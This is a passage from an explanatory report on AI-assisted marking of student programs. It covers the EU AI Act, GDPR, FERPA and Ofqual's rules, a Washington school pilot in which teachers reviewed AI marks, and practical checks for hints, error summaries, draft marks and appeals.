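Staff who know about automation bias can still miss errors. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. The trials with TAs suggest that a TA with 200 drafts to approve by Friday may know about over-reliance and still approve them unread.

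A related duty already applies to providers and deployers of both marking and feedback tools. The amended Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires them to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Automated decisions and student data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is already binding. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, a contract requires the decision or a law authorises it. When an institution relies on consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

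A mark that decides whether a student passes a degree could well have such an effect, but a mark for one weekly exercise probably doesn't. Article 22 also covers ordinary software, so replacing the language model with a test suite doesn't remove the problem. Having staff approve marks as a formality doesn't remove it either. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score automatically is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The case didn't concern education, but its reasoning could apply to a draft mark that staff almost always accept.

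The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2017 that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments are personal data. A university that sends students' programs to a model provider therefore needs a legal basis and, if the provider processes them on the university's behalf, a contract that limits it to the university's instructions. An instructor who pastes a student's program into a personal chatbot account probably has neither.

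In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally bars federally funded schools and universities from disclosing identifiable student records without consent. But they can share records with a contractor that does work their own staff would otherwise do, if they keep control over how the contractor uses the records.

Courses can reduce the privacy risk by removing names and student numbers from files before sending them to a model provider. Software can easily delete a standard header, but it may miss a name in a comment or a file path such as `/Users/ana/homework3`. A course can avoid sending code to a provider by running an open model on the university's own computers, but it should test that model separately, because small open models have often been less accurate.

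### Exam regulators in England and Wales

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, doesn't allow AI to be the only marker of a student's work. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, from the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications, explains that the rule follows from Ofqual's definition of an assessor as a person. The rule also applies when schools and colleges mark the work for a qualification themselves. Ofqual told awarding organisations about the rule in September 2023, and its reasons included possible bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency, according to Tes' *Exams*. Ofqual updated its policy paper in July 2026 but kept the same regulatory approach, according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

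The rule doesn't prevent AI from assisting a human marker. Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper meant to encourage discussion, considers several ways to combine AI and human marking. Ofqual (2024) distinguishes AI from computer-based marking with fixed criteria, which seems to include an ordinary test suite. None of this binds universities when they mark work for their own degrees, which Ofqual doesn't regulate.

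In Wales, awarding bodies must by law follow the regulator's Standard Conditions. Qualifications Wales' *Our updated position statement on artificial intelligence* notes Ofqual's position on using AI as the sole marker and reports that stakeholders consider human checks important. Those views inform the regulator's policy but are not binding rules.

### Teachers who reviewed AI marks

*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how 19 school teachers in Washington state oversaw AI grading. The teachers tried a platform called Colleague AI in 33 classrooms, where students submitted 936 pieces of work. About 30% of the classes were in programming or science. The teachers could see the AI's feedback and marks before returning their own.

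Some of the errors were easy to spot. The platform marked some students out of 20 on a marine biology teacher's 10-point assessment, a mistake that software could have caught. Recognizing other errors required knowledge of the class. An engineering teacher reported that the AI "took points off for things not in the rubric" and applied standards beyond the students' current level.

An English teacher's students asked why some feedback was so positive when the score was low. The teacher then had to explain or correct the AI's mark, which takes time that a measure of grading speed would miss.

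Teachers also rewrote feedback that was accurate but didn't sound like them. One asked the AI to turn its comments into a single paragraph "in teacher voice". A maths teacher said the tool saves time only if the comments match what the teacher would have written, because "otherwise I have to re-do it anyway".

The teachers generally trusted the comments more than the marks. Of the 13 who returned surveys, 57% found the feedback clear and useful for students, teachers or both, while 18% called it incorrect or misleading. The sample was small and consisted of volunteers, and several of the researchers worked for the company behind the platform. The study didn't measure how many wrong marks the teachers missed.

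*AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025), the wider report on the pilot, describes safeguards that other schools could copy. Each school district signed an agreement with the company that included a privacy policy. Teachers prepared an AI-free version of every activity, so students could opt out without affecting their standing in the class.

### Four uses compared

The law lets course staff decide most working arrangements. How much checking a tool needs depends on how much harm its errors could do and who could notice them.

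| Use | Cost of an error | Who can notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Practice hint | Lost time, or a working program broken | The student, by running the code |
| Summary of common errors | Class time spent on the wrong problem | The teacher, by opening some of the programs |
| Draft mark that staff approve | A wrong mark, if the reviewer accepts it | The reviewer, and later the student |
| Final mark without review | A wrong mark | Only the student |

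Practice hints need the least supervision. Before term, staff can run the tool on 100 failed programs from an earlier year and read every hint. If they find three false hints, the tool's rate of false hints is probably between 1% and 9%, well below the 25% at which hints stopped saving time on average in the earlier example. The test suite should decide whether a program is correct, and the model should give a hint only after a test fails. During the course, staff can read a few hints each week, including some that students rated helpful, because students often believe false hints. Practice hints don't affect marks, so students need no appeal process, but they should have an easy way to ask a person for help.

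A summary of common errors can be wrong about a few students and still be useful. To test the tool, an instructor can count the errors in 50 old programs by hand and compare the counts with the model's summary. The test suite should select the failing programs, and the model should describe what went wrong in them. If the model reports that 40 students made the same mistake with `range(n)`, the instructor can open five of those programs before planning a lesson around it. A tracing question in class will show whether students misunderstand `range`. No appeals process is needed if the summary names no students. If it names students, they should be able to see and correct what it reports about them, and staff shouldn't use it for grading.

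Marks drafted by a model need a more demanding test. The course should take an assignment that two people have already marked independently and check whether the model agrees with them as closely as they agree with each other. It should also plant some wrong marks among the drafts and count how many the reviewers catch. Instructors checked both the rubric and the results of the notebook autograder, but nobody measured what those checks missed.

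The test suite should determine whether the program works, and the model should propose partial credit and comments on style. If the model deducts points for a fault the tests didn't reveal, it should supply an input that triggers the fault. Reviewers should decide on their own mark before they see the model's, at least for a random sample and for students close to the pass mark. This uses up some of the time the tool saves, but it is the only part of the process that shows whether reviewers are still judging the work themselves.

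When a student appeals, someone who has seen neither the draft nor the approved mark should grade the program again. The course therefore needs to keep the submission, the rubric, the model version, the model's draft and any changes staff made. If students have longer than six months to appeal, the Act's minimum period for keeping logs is too short.

The EU AI Act will also give people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in some decisions that significantly affect them, but receiving an explanation doesn't change a student's mark. In England and Wales, the body that reviews university students' complaints can't overrule academic judgement. It is unclear whether this limit should apply to a mark that a model proposed and a lecturer approved within seconds.

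If no one reviews a model's marks before they become final, correcting errors depends on appeals, which do this badly. Suppose a model marks 400 programs and gets 20 wrong, 10 too high and 10 too low. If half the students marked too low appeal successfully, 15 wrong marks remain, including all 10 that were too high. Some of the remaining errors also fall on students who are less confident about complaining.

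A course that still wants to use a model this way should first run it in the background for a full term while staff mark everything, and should set the largest error it will accept before seeing the results. Staff should continue to mark a random sample every term. Any student should be able to have a person mark their work from scratch without first proving the model wrong. If an appeal succeeds, staff should look for the same mistake in everyone else's marks.

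Test suites are a better choice than language models for marks that no person reviews. If an exercise states that passing the tests earns the points, the result is repeatable and a student can check it by running the program. Staff still have to correct the suite and everyone's marks when a student shows that a test is wrong.

### How much to automate

Teachers who favour more automation mainly cite speed. One English teacher in the Washington pilot usually took two to three weeks to grade students' writing, and the students loved the idea of getting results quickly. An engineering teacher compared the AI to a new TA whose first comments let students improve their work immediately, while the teacher still decided the grade. Some struggling students also liked getting feedback before they showed their work to anyone else.

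Supporters can also argue that a model would apply one standard to the whole class, whereas human graders may disagree widely about the same program. But a model can be consistently too harsh, so this argument supports using the model only once a course has compared the model's standard with its own. A stronger argument is that students in large courses often get no comments otherwise. In one trial, giving TAs model-written drafts led them to write feedback on more answers.

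Opponents worry about who is responsible for a mark. FE News, a British news site for further education, defends Ofqual's ban on sole AI marking by calling assessment part of a social contract between learners, providers, employers and the public. In this view, a qualification is worth only as much as people's confidence in it, so it matters that a person made the judgement even if a model would have given the same mark. This is a good reason for a person to be responsible for the mark, but it isn't evidence that the person's mark is more accurate.

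Students object too. According to Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), most are strongly against letting academics mark with AI. In the Washington pilot, a science teacher asked students whether the AI could grade all their work, and they all said no. They feared it would work like a checklist and wanted the teacher to see their jokes and emotions.

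Teachers also learn less about their students when they stop reading their programs. An instructor who reads 40 programs with the same loop error learns how students think about loops, including things that no rubric covers. Liu and colleagues report that automatic summaries of students' questions saved teachers hours of scanning and helped them decide what to reteach, so a model can replace some of this reading. But a summary contains only what the model detected, and a teacher who never opens the programs can't tell what is missing.

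The science teacher thought the AI's feedback was better than her own. Her students still wanted her to read their work, but they liked the idea of using the AI's grade to check it before handing it in.
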